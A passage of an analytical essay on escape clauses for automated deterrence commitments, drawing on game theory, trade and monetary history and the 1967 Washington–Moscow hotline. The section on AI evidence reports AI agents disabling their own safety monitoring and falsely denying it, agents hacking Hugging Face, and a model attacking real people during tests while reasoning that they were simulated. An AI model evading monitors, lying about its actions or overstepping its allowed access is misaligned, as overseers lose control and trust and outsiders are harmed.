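Making the log harder to forge helps much more than making it easier for innocent challengers to produce. In the first row, the chance of an accident is 50 percent once the log is produced. If every innocent challenger could produce the log, that chance would rise to 53 percent. Cutting the forgery rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 91 percent instead. Adding a second, equally good piece of evidence would raise it to 90 percent, but only if forging one did not make the other easier to forge, so a second log from the same computer would add little.

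The judge could rule on the final probability or on the evidence alone, and the difference matters greatly for deterrence. Suppose relations are so good that, before the alarm, the chance of an attack seemed to be only one in a thousand. The alarm is then about 98 percent likely to be false, and still 85 percent likely after the challenger has failed to produce the log. A judge who went by probability would release the challenger without proof, so the safest time to attack would be when relations were best.

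A clause that requires the log, regardless of what the judge believes, avoids this. It releases 90 percent of the innocent and 10 percent of the guilty at all times, so the deterrence limit is 85, which is enough to deter even the attack worth 80. But the judge must sometimes order the punishment of a challenger who is probably innocent. A company might accept this in a price war, but for a nuclear reply it is a strong argument against using such a clause, and against automating the reply at all.

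### What could count as evidence about an AI system

If the challenger claims that its own AI system acted by accident, the judge needs evidence about what the system did and what its owner had told it to do. The most obvious source is a log. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log since it was signed, but not that the log was accurate or complete when it was signed. A log is more convincing if an outsider received a copy before the incident, when the owner had no reason to falsify it.

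The AI system's own account is much weaker evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and that one of them had falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such a failure could leave a gap in the records a judge would need. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. If an owner with full access to its system cannot explain the system's behaviour, a rival's judge is unlikely to do better in ten days. An escape clause should therefore depend on what the owner ordered, which records can sometimes establish, and not on why the system acted as it did.

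Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge might hope to find the motive there, but this written reasoning may be becoming less useful. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's tests suggest GPT-6 Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor.

Records from network operators, cameras or other sensors are useful because neither the AI system nor its owner wrote them. Large archives can also help show whether an incident was isolated. After its four incidents, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A suspicious defender would probably want a different company's model to do the review.

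Investigators can also replay an incident by putting the same system into a copy of the situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident in July 2026. During its security tests, models had acted against real people unconnected to the tests, although AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

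These replays make a claim of accident more plausible by showing that the model tended to overstep without orders. They cannot rule out that someone gave an order on a particular occasion, or that an owner chose the model because of this tendency. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a replay. Newer models did better in this case, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

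A single replay may also miss the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the original tests. At that rate, one replay would miss the behaviour about four times in five, and ten independent replays would all miss it about one time in ten. The clause would need to specify how many replays to run, because otherwise a challenger could keep running them until it got the result it wanted.

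### Proving innocence without giving away secrets

The logs that would clear a challenger may also reveal how its systems work and where they are weak. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over territory. One makes an offer without knowing whether the other has a strong army. The other could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the site, but it would not guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

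Secrecy also makes silence harder to interpret. Starting from even odds, a challenger that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being innocent if innocent challengers produce the log 90 percent of the time. If fear of exposure cuts that rate to 45 percent, the chance rises to 38 percent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a solution. Each side hands its decisions to a program that examines the other side's program before acting or revealing anything. A challenger's program could release its logs only to a defender whose program would stand down if the logs showed an accident and would not exploit anything else in them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, the players can reach any feasible outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as if the others punished it. These include outcomes without an avoidable war.

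Two such programs could wait forever for each other to go first. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small fixed probability. An opponent can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

Showing the program to a rival might reveal the secrets, so they also suggest a sealed computing environment where copies of both systems would read each other's full code and report only the agreed answers. The environment would erase everything if a copy tried to send out more.

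The theory assumes that whatever a player discloses is true and that each side can be sure the program it inspects really controls the other's behaviour. Both conditions are hard to arrange. A judge's main worry is forgery, and the second condition raises the same difficulty as the two robots whose actions might not match their code. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the transparency this requires. It would be simpler to have an inspector, trusted by both sides, see all the logs and report only whether they show an accident, but rivals close to conflict may not be able to agree on an inspector.

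### Staged accidents and interested judges

A challenger that knows the clause can prepare evidence of an error before it attacks. It can write innocent-looking instructions, leave a fault in its settings to blame later and keep the real order out of the logs. Deterrence therefore depends on the forgery rate of a well-prepared attacker, which may be far above the average. If the attack is worth 80 to the challenger, a forgery rate of 10 percent still deters it, but 20 percent would make the attack worthwhile.

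The defender cannot rule out staged accidents, but it can make them harder to carry out. It can insist on records that outsiders held before the event, and choose which ones to examine only after the challenger claims an accident, so that the challenger does not know in advance what to forge. It can also require stronger evidence for repeated claims. If a genuine accident has a 5 percent chance in any year, independent accidents in two given years have only a one in 400 chance. A second claim soon after the first deserves more suspicion, although an unrepaired fault could also explain it.

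The judge may be a bigger weakness than the evidence. A defender that judges its own case has 40 to gain by accepting any excuse, and an angry defender may reject good evidence. Outsiders would have reason to doubt the ruling either way. AISI was in a somewhat similar position in 2026, when it investigated an incident that its own tests had caused. It planned an independent review by METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, while Anthropic made its own assessment. For an escape clause, the parties would have to name the reviewer and agree on its access in advance, because a ten-day holding period would leave little time to do so. Either side may still put pressure on the reviewer, which is one reason to divide the decision among several people.

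### When the deadline comes before the answer

A check for errors is of no use if the punishment happens first. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later. The findings from the replays followed on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. An innocent owner may not even know it has something to explain. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face until a week after the event, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If Hugging Face had adopted a committed policy with a three-day deadline, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to claim.

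A longer holding period gives the innocent more time, but the guilty can use that time to disable the system, move out of reach or win the dispute. Suppose the defender has a 2 percent chance each day of losing its ability to punish. With a forgery rate of 10 percent, the deterrence limit would fall from 85 to about 74 after a week's delay, so the threat would no longer deter the attack worth 80. After 87 days the limit would be about 15, too low to deter even an attack worth 30.

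How long to wait before punishing therefore depends on how long the punishment can be delayed and still work. A company can start a price war next month almost as easily as today. A government that expects incoming missiles to destroy its own has only minutes to launch them. In 1983, Soviet radar would have left 14 minutes. That is enough time to check whether missiles are coming, but not whether they were launched by accident. A defender whose weapons can survive a first strike can wait much longer, so protecting those weapons may do more to spare the innocent than speeding up the check.

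The defender can also use different deadlines for different errors. A second sensor might show within minutes whether anything happened, while the defender could extend the deadline for a claim of accident if the challenger quickly produced hard evidence, such as access to the system involved. The clause must limit the number and length of extensions. Otherwise, a defender that wanted to avoid punishing could keep extending the deadline until everyone had lost interest, which would amount to wrongful revocation.

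### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof should normally fall on whoever can get the evidence. The challenger should have to prove an accident, since it holds the instructions and logs. The defender's staff should have to prove an error in the policy's own code. They should have to prove it to an outsider, because the challenger may never have seen the code and the defender has a motive to find fault with it.

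It is unfair to make a challenger prove that someone else carried out an attack, because even an innocent challenger may have no evidence beyond its own denial. The defender should guard against blaming the wrong party earlier, by requiring good evidence of who was responsible before the trigger can fire. It should also confirm that an attack took place before it asks anyone to explain one.

Many checks will be inconclusive, and Halac and Yared point out that the rule has to specify what happens when an audit reveals nothing. If an inconclusive check cancelled the punishment, a guilty challenger would only have to spoil the evidence, which is usually easier than forging it. If attackers managed this half the time, the threat would no longer deter an attack worth 80. So when the damage is certain and only its cause is in doubt, the system should carry out the punishment at the end of the holding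 period. When the defender cannot establish that anything happened, it should stand down, even though this will let off a few attackers who leave no visible damage.

A defender that punishes after an inconclusive check will sometimes punish an innocent challenger. In the example of the alarm in quiet times, a challenger that could not produce the log still had a 37 percent chance of being innocent. The defender could reduce the harm by deciding in advance to give unclear cases a lighter punishment, or a reversible one such as a price cut or a suspension of trade. It has neither option if its only punishment is irreversible.

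## Putting a price on escape

Some evidence of an error is secret or arrives too late to satisfy a judge, so another kind of escape clause requires no proof. The defender may stop its system for any reason, but it loses something valuable each time. If the loss is the right size, the defender will accept it after an error but not after a real attack, and nobody else has to decide which happened.

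### Two models of paid escape

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) studies a government that wants low inflation but is tempted to allow a little more of it to create jobs. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the government gets the inflation without the jobs. It can do better by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession.

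Lohmann's remedy is to let the government dismiss the banker, but only at a loss to itself. Suppose that loss is 20. In a mild recession, the government loses 5 from the banker's strictness, so it leaves the banker alone and the commitment holds. In a severe recession, it would lose 50, and the banker knows that it would rather lose 20 by dismissing him. The banker therefore relaxes policy until the government no longer gains from a dismissal, so the government never has to use its power.

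*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines escape clauses in trade agreements. Two governments have promised each other low tariffs, but neither can predict how hard its own industries will press for protection. When the pressure comes, a government can keep its promise, break it and end cooperation for good, or use an escape clause, which lets it raise tariffs for a while if it accepts a penalty.

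Suppose future cooperation is worth 80 to a government, and raising tariffs would gain it 10 in most years, 50 in a bad year and 120 in a very bad one. With a penalty of 30, the government keeps its promise in most years and pays to escape in bad and very bad ones. A penalty of 5 is too low because the government would escape every year. A penalty of 100 is too high because in a very bad year the government would break the agreement, gaining 120 and losing 80, rather than pay 100 to escape, and the agreement would collapse. In general, the government stays in the agreement as long as either the gain from raising tariffs or the penalty is smaller than the value of future cooperation.

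Rosendorff and Milner prove that, with a well-chosen penalty, both governments do at least as well as they would without an escape clause. They also argue that governments sign agreements more readily when they know they can escape. A government will pay the penalty without being forced to, because losing the agreement would be worse for it. An international body only has to confirm the payment and tell the other members.

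### A price that separates errors from attacks

Suppose that the defender loses 40 by punishing a real attacker, as before, but loses 90 by punishing an innocent rival, because the innocent rival hits back. If the price of stopping the system is 60, the defender will let it go ahead after a real attack, since losing 40 is better than paying 60, and will stop it after a false trigger, since paying 60 is better than losing 90.

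A defender that is unsure has to weigh the two costs. If p is the chance that the trigger was false, punishing costs it 40 + 50p on average. That is more than 60 when p is above 0.4, so the defender revokes only if it thinks an error is more than 40 percent likely. For any price k, the threshold is:

p = (k − cost of punishing an attacker) / (cost of punishing an innocent rival − cost of punishing an attacker)

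The defender can base this judgement on secret intelligence or knowledge of its own faulty code, without revealing either. But the judgement also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. The table uses the alarm from the running example and assumes the defender then receives private evidence that is correct nine times out of ten.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Average cost of punishing if the evidence points to an attack | Average cost of punishing if it points to an error |
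|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83 | 90 |
| 1% | 58 | 89 |
| 10% | 43 | 81 |

The defender will follow its evidence only if the price lies between the two costs. A price of 60 works in the middle row, where the deterrence limit is again 85. It is too low in the top row, where the defender would pay after every alarm and the threat would deter nothing. No single price works in all three rows, because the price must be above 83 in the top row and below 81 in the bottom row. The defender could let the price vary with the state of relations, but it would have to fix the formula before any trigger fired.

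The main limit of the mechanism is that the defender's decision to pay depends on what punishment would cost it, which may have nothing to do with whether the rival is guilty. In the original running example, punishment costs 40 whether the defender is responding to an error or an attack, so no price can separate the two. If the price is below 40, the defender always pays and the threat is a bluff. If it is above 40, the defender never pays and might as well have no escape clause.

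A price on escape can lead a defender to spare an attacker and punish an innocent rival, because an attacker that has prepared for a fight may be more dangerous to punish than a rival taken by surprise. If the defender would lose 90 by punishing the attacker and 40 by punishing the rival, and escape is priced at 60, it would pay to avoid punishing the attacker but would still punish the rival.

A defender could create the missing difference by accepting liability for punishing an innocent rival. Suppose it must pay 50 in compensation if an inquiry later finds that it did so, and the inquiry is right 90 percent of the time. The average cost of punishing rises from 40 to 85 after a false trigger, but only to 45 after a real attack. With an escape price of 60, the defender would again pay to escape after a false trigger and punish after a real attack. The inquiry has to check the facts, but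 it can take months, because the defender decides based on what it expects the inquiry to find. An investigation as slow as the UK AI Security Institute's replays would finish too late to prevent a punishment but soon enough to settle compensation.

Lohmann's central banker suggests a further risk if the committed system can plan. A system designed to punish as heavily as possible could learn that its owner will pay 60 to avoid a loss of 90. It might then reduce the punishment until it cost the owner just under 60. The owner would let it continue, and an innocent rival would suffer about two-thirds of the full punishment. A simple device that either punishes in full or stops would avoid this.

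### Collecting the price

In the trade model, a government that escapes without paying loses its partners' cooperation. A challenger has no similar reason to insist on payment, since the defender has just spared it a loss of 100. The system therefore has to collect the payment itself. The defender could place a deposit with an outside party before switching the policy on, and the program could accept a stop order only after the deposit was forfeited. If the defender could later recover the money through a friendly court or a new law, it would expect to pay less than 60 and might stop the system after real attacks too.

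The deposit must also be worth enough to matter when a party is deciding whether to escape. A company can deposit a sum comparable to the cost of a price war, but no government could deposit anything comparable to the losses from a nuclear war. For the gravest threats, a government would have to stake something other than money, such as its leader's position.

The penalty for using an escape clause has to fall on whoever decides to use it. Obstfeld (1991) makes this point about governments that devalue their currency in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*. A penalty that falls on society as a whole will not make an official follow the best rule, because the official's interests after the event still differ from those society had when it wrote the rule. Obstfeld's example of a better penalty is to cut the official's salary and put the money into the government's budget,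 which hurts the official without making society poorer.

Paying the rival would reward staged errors. Suppose the rival received the 60 and could set off the trigger with a harmless stunt. If the defender recognised the error nine times out of ten, the rival would gain 44 per stunt on average, including the times it was punished. Paying the rival would also make real attacks more attractive. When an attack is so well disguised that the defender revokes half the time, the deterrence limit is 47 if the money goes elsewhere but about 21 if it goes to the rival, so an attack worth 30 to the rival would no longer be deterred.

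Trade law compensates the other side because exporters lose sales when a government escapes its promise. The target of a threat, by contrast, benefits when the defender calls it off, so it needs no compensation. The safest course is to destroy the deposit or give it to a charity that neither side cares much about and that has no way of causing a false trigger.

A guilty rival might still secretly refund part of the price. If it gave the defender 30 towards the 60, the defender would lose only 30 by stopping, compared with 40 by punishing, and the rival would avoid a loss of 100. To prevent such a deal, the price must exceed the two sides' combined loss from punishment after a real attack, which is 140. Their combined loss after a false trigger is 190, so a price of 160 would prevent a deal after a real attack but still allow one after a false trigger. However, an innocent rival would then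 have to contribute at least 70 towards the price.

### What happened to promises with an exit

The gold standard, world trade law and the European Union's budget rules have all had escape clauses for long enough to leave a record. But these are promises and rules rather than threats, which weakens the comparison considerably. Breaking a trade promise hurts a government's partners, so they look closely at its excuse, whereas an opponent is glad when a defender drops a threat. Governments also keep or break economic promises every year, which gives them chances to rebuild a reputation that a rarely tested defender lacks. The record is therefore some evidence of whether a commitment survives a suspension and whether a higher price makes escape rarer, but not of whether an opponent would still be deterred.

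Arms control is closer to AI policy than trade is, but Rosendorff and Milner found that arms treaties have rarely included escape clauses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the SALT agreements did not provide for temporary suspension, although some allowed a country to withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands to break an arms treaty than a trade agreement. Another possible reason is that a rival might use even a short suspension to gain a lasting military advantage.

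| Commitment | Trigger | Judge | Price | Use | Did the commitment recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | Major war | The government itself | Falling prices on the way back to the old gold value | Britain in 1797 and 1914, the United States in 1862 | Yes, until the 1930s |
| World trade law | Serious injury to an industry from imports | The importing government, after an investigation | Compensation or retaliation, waived for three years since 1995 | 150 times from 1950 to 1994 | The agreement survived, but governments found cheaper exits |
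| EU general clause | Severe downturn in the euro area or the EU | The Commission and national ministers | None on use | Once, from 2020 to 2023 | The rules returned, but a new exception soon followed |
| EU national clause | Exceptional circumstances, here defence and later energy needs | EU ministers, on the Commission's advice | None on use, budget cuts or higher taxes later | 19 states by November 2026 | Too early to tell |

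#### Gold in wartime

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Bordo and Kydland argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1992) that the public understood this promise to have an exception. In a major war, the government could stop the exchange and print money, as long as it returned to the old price afterwards.

Britain used the exception in 1797, when people rushed to withdraw gold under the threat of a French invasion. Most people expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the war ended. Parliament set dates for the return in 1816 and 1818, and each time the Bank of England asked for a delay. Bordo and Kydland regard these delays as breaches of the rule, though they give more weight to the eventual return at the old price.

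The American return to gold after the Civil War was even less certain. Congress began withdrawing the wartime paper money in 1866 and stopped in 1868 after prices fell. The law that restored gold payments passed by a single vote in 1875. Investors nevertheless seem to have expected the return for most of that time. Estimates from bond prices show their confidence dipping in early 1876, before an election in which one candidate opposed the return.

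The hardest part of the escape for the government was the return, when it had to push prices down to restore the old value of its currency. It was therefore most tempted to break its promise after the emergency had passed. Bordo and Kydland think that keeping the promise in 1821 may have helped Britain finance more of the First World War by borrowing and printing money. Britain returned to gold at the old price again in 1925, after another painful fall in prices, but abandoned gold in 1931.

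*The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1994) compares 21 countries. Britain, France, Germany and the United States kept to the rule from 1880 to 1914, while countries such as Argentina and Chile left gold repeatedly, often because of government deficits or bank failures as well as wars. Bordo and Schwartz point out that the public can verify a war much more easily than the cause of a financial crisis, so a suspension during a crisis arouses more suspicion. The clause with the best record in this history therefore had a trigger that everyone could see, which supports checking for errors at least as much as it supports putting a price on escape.

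#### Safeguards in world trade

An escape clause in GATT, the postwar trade agreement, let a government restrict imports that were seriously injuring one of its industries. A government that used the clause had to compensate the exporting countries or accept equivalent retaliation. In the United States, a government commission investigates the injury and the president decides whether to grant protection.

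Governments used the escape clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they invoked the rules against dumping (selling abroad at an unfairly low price) more than 2,000 times from 1970. The dumping rules required no compensation because they treated the exporter as the wrongdoer. Governments also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales, and exporters had a reason to agree because the limits let them charge higher prices.

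Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the high price drove governments away from the escape clause. The evidence fits but does not isolate the effect of the price, because the clause also required the strongest proof of injury. Officials at the time seem to have agreed with Rosendorff and Milner. When they created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they banned voluntary limits and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of a safeguard.

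For a committed AI policy, the price must apply to every way of stopping the system. If stopping it openly costs 60 but a technician can stop it for free by disconnecting a sensor, the defender will have the sensor disconnected and claim it was faulty. Just as importers accused exporters of dumping, the defender could also claim that the rival had tampered with the system and that the price therefore did not apply.

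#### Budget rules in the European Union

The EU limits its members' deficits and debts. In 2011, after the financial crisis, it added a general escape clause for a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The European Commission explained this in March 2020, when it was preparing to use the clause, and finance ministers agreed within days that the pandemic met the condition. They also declared that they remained "fully committed" to the rules, according to EU Reporter's *Coronavirus finance ministers agree to the use of the general escape clause* (2020).

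A government gave up nothing at the time by using the clause, which stayed in force for almost four years. In March 2021 the Commission said it would decide when to end the clause mainly by whether economic activity had returned to its late-2019 level (EU Reporter, *Relaxation of fiscal rules extended to start of 2023*). In May 2022 it recommended another year for a much looser reason, "major uncertainties" (Table.Media, *Brussels postpones the debt problem*, 2022). The European Commission (2023) then announced that the clause would end that December and that country-specific targets would resume.

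The next exception, for defence, came in 2025. The European Commission invited all member states to apply to use their national escape clauses. Under the procedure it set out, the Commission makes a recommendation on each request and the Council, which consists of national ministers, decides. Ministers approved the first 15 requests together in July (Euronews, 2025). A government can exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5 percent of national income a year until 2028. Since 2026, part of this allowance can also go to measures that reduce fossil fuel imports. Pench (2025), in *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure*, called the cap legally questionable and doubted that anyone would enforce it.

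Governments have to bring their budgets back into line after using the clause, and this seems to have discouraged some from using it. In October 2026, 18 states were using the clause, but heavily indebted ones had made little or no use of it, probably because they expected the largest cuts later (Heimberger, 2026, *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*). But Italy, one of Heimberger's examples, had already applied in September. The Commission found that the extra spending would not endanger Italy's finances in the medium term (Xinhua, 2026, *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*), and ministers approved the request on 9 November (Di Capua, 2026, *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia*).

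On the same day, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, warned that deficits remained high and called compliance "imperative" for the credibility of the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (2026). The rules had been back in force for little more than a year when the second exception began, so their credibility has not yet been properly tested. The ministers who judge each request may need an exception themselves, which could make them lenient. A panel of governments that all held committed policies could become lenient for the same reason.

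### When the expectation of escape forces it

Even the right price on escape may fail if people expect the commitment to be abandoned. In Obstfeld's model, a government fixes its exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost. Workers agree their wages in advance. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to make up for the price rises it would bring. The higher wages cause unemployment unless the government devalues, so it becomes more willing to accept the political cost. It then devalues as the workers expected, although it would have held the rate in the same economic conditions if they had trusted it.

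The same price can therefore lead to several outcomes. In one of Obstfeld's examples, the best outcome is a 13 percent chance of devaluation in each period. This causes a loss of 0.87, compared with 1 for an unbreakable exchange rate, so the escape clause helps. But the same political cost can also lead to two other outcomes, with losses of 2.4 and 3.3. In the worst one, the government devalues almost every time. Obstfeld concludes that the right price is necessary but not sufficient, and that choosing it requires more knowledge of the economy than any government has.

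Bordo and Schwartz describe similar trouble in practice. Between the world wars, governments could not safely suspend gold payments temporarily, because investors doubted that they would resume them and would have moved their money abroad. Under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after 1945, a country could change its rate in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that nobody defined. Speculators learned to attack a currency when they expected a change. Rosendorff and Milner attribute Britain and Italy's departure from a later European system in 1992 to rules that had become too rigid. Obstfeld's 1991 model suggests that doubts about the governments' resolve could also have contributed.

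In deterrence, the challenger's preparations could have the same role as the workers' wages. Suppose the company with the automatic pricing system can pay 60 to stop its price war. A rival that expects the price war will stay out, or enter cautiously enough that fighting it would cost the company 40. A rival that expects the company to pay will build a large factory and sign long contracts with customers. It can then survive a long price war, which would cost the company 70, so the company pays the 60, as the rival expected.

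An escape price of 80 would remove this second outcome and still let the company stop a mistaken price war that would cost it 90. The company therefore has to set the escape price high enough for its commitment to hold against the best-prepared rival it might face. If such a rival could raise the cost of fighting above 90, any escape price that high would also be too high to be worth paying to end a mistaken war.

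## What hotlines can and cannot do in a crisis

A penalty for using an escape clause still leaves the defender to judge for itself whether an error has occurred. The challenger often already knows, and a hotline lets it tell the defender within minutes, but the defender must then decide whether to believe it.

### Why a denial proves so little

Suppose a missile from the challenger's territory lands in the defender's, and the challenger calls to say it was an accident. A guilty challenger would make this call as well as an innocent one, because it might avoid a loss of 100 by doing so. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that the sender faces no penalty for sending it and the receiver can't check it. Like the log in an escape clause, a call makes an accident look more likely only if an innocent challenger is more likely to produce it than a guilty one. If both would certainly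 call, a defender who thought an accident and an attack equally likely should still think so after the call.

A hotline call alone cannot be enough to stop a committed policy. If it were, every attacker would call, and the defender, which wants to halt anyway, would accept the call as an excuse.

Even so, diplomats do change one another's minds in private. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, accepts that threats that require no sacrifice to make sometimes cannot affect a hostile state's views, but describes several ways such exchanges can still be informative.

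A hotline message can be credible when both sides want to avoid war. If two ships are about to collide and one captain radios that he is turning right, the other can believe him because neither wants a collision. Similarly, a claim that an attack was an accident can be informative if deliberate attackers would want credit for it. A government that shells a border post to force a concession has to admit it, or the other side will not know what to concede. But an attacker that only wants to do damage has every reason to call it an accident.

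Reputation can also make a message believable. In *The Might of the Pen*, Sartori (2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other indefinitely. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants, so states have a reason to be honest.

Fear of losing credibility may not be enough to stop a challenger from lying about an attack. Suppose a false claim of accident saves the challenger 100, but the lie later comes out and nobody believes its next claim. If a real accident sets off the defender's policy in 5 percent of years, the challenger loses an average of 5 a year by not being believed. Those losses would take 20 years to match the gain from the lie. For reputation to deter the lie, it therefore has to matter in the challenger's other dealings too.

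Finally, the sender can point to evidence the receiver can check. The message then works like the evidence in an escape clause, and the hotline only delivers it sooner.

However convincing the message is, it helps against a committed policy only if someone at the other end can still stop the system.

### The link between Washington and Moscow

Before 1963, urgent messages between the superpowers moved at the speed of ordinary telegrams. Ruhl (2024) reports in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled giving his messages to a messenger and hoping he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

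In 1958, Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, proposed to American officials a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, recount that the United States formally proposed the line in April 1962, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis that October showed how badly the two leaders needed it. Their governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

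The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserved the hotline for emergencies and made each government responsible for keeping its end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader. The main circuit was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

The link was a teletype, which prints typed messages at the other end. The original proposal was for a telephone, but officials feared that hasty decisions, emotional outbursts or mistranslation during a conversation could make war more likely. Text gave leaders time to think. Agreements in 1971 and 1984 added a satellite circuit and then fax machines, which could send maps and charts.

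In a second agreement in 1971, the two governments promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons that might create a risk of war, and to give warning of certain planned missile launches. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. The centers exchange routine notices about missile launches and arms control.

Advance notice of a launch is more informative than an explanation afterwards. If a government announces the time and direction of a test, the other side can compare them with what its radar shows. A government could still disguise a planned attack as an announced test, but only if the attack looked like the test. Accidents are harder to handle because nobody can announce them in advance.

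### Twenty messages in June 1967

The link carried little except New Year's greetings until the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. The Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria, while the United States was close to Israel. Between 5 and 10 June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages, 19 of them between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. Simon and Simon count this as the first of 11 known episodes in which the superpowers used the hotline during the Cold War.

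Neither Johnson nor Kosygin had used the hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting. Almost everything in Kosygin's first message, on the morning of 5 June, could have waited a few hours. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials had drafted it before the war began, perhaps to gain time for their allies, because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon admit that Moscow may not have known this.

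The next day Johnson used the link to complain about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he wrote that accusing the United States of aggression did not help, and told Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already made the same complaint through ordinary channels, with little effect. This time the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. They reported that none had, and the accusations disappeared from the Soviet media.

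The message worked because Kosygin could check it without relying on Johnson's word. But he never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had privately dropped.

The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said American aircraft were heading to the scene. Without an explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Kosygin had not yet heard of the attack and passed the news to Egypt. In a U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* recorded in 1968, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, called this the right way to use the hotline and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

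On 10 June, Kosygin used the same link to make a threat. Israeli forces were advancing into Syria, and he warned that the Soviet Union would take steps "including military" unless they stopped within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that those words were there.

Johnson's advisers worried that too polite an answer might look like backing down. He sent a calm reply anyway, but he also took a step that Moscow could see. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* reports that Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean after Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move immediately. A month later, in *LBJ and Arthur Goldberg, 15 July 1967*, Johnson described speaking softly to Kosygin while moving the ships "right up there close to them".

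The leaders had disagreed for hours about what was happening in Syria. Later that morning, television coverage of the UN Security Council helped settle the matter by showing that Israel had accepted the arrangements for a cease-fire. The tension eased, and Johnson added the news to his next message.

The text link was also slower than its reputation suggests. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times for that morning, in Washington time:

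| Kosygin's message | Sent | Received in Washington | Rough translation ready | Reached Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:00 | 9:05 |
| Second | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:00 | 10:05 |
| Third | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:40 | 11:43 |

Kosygin's first message took 17 minutes to reach Johnson, whose reply left Washington 34 minutes later. In 1983, Soviet radar would have left only 14 minutes for a decision, so a message that slow would have arrived too late to influence it.

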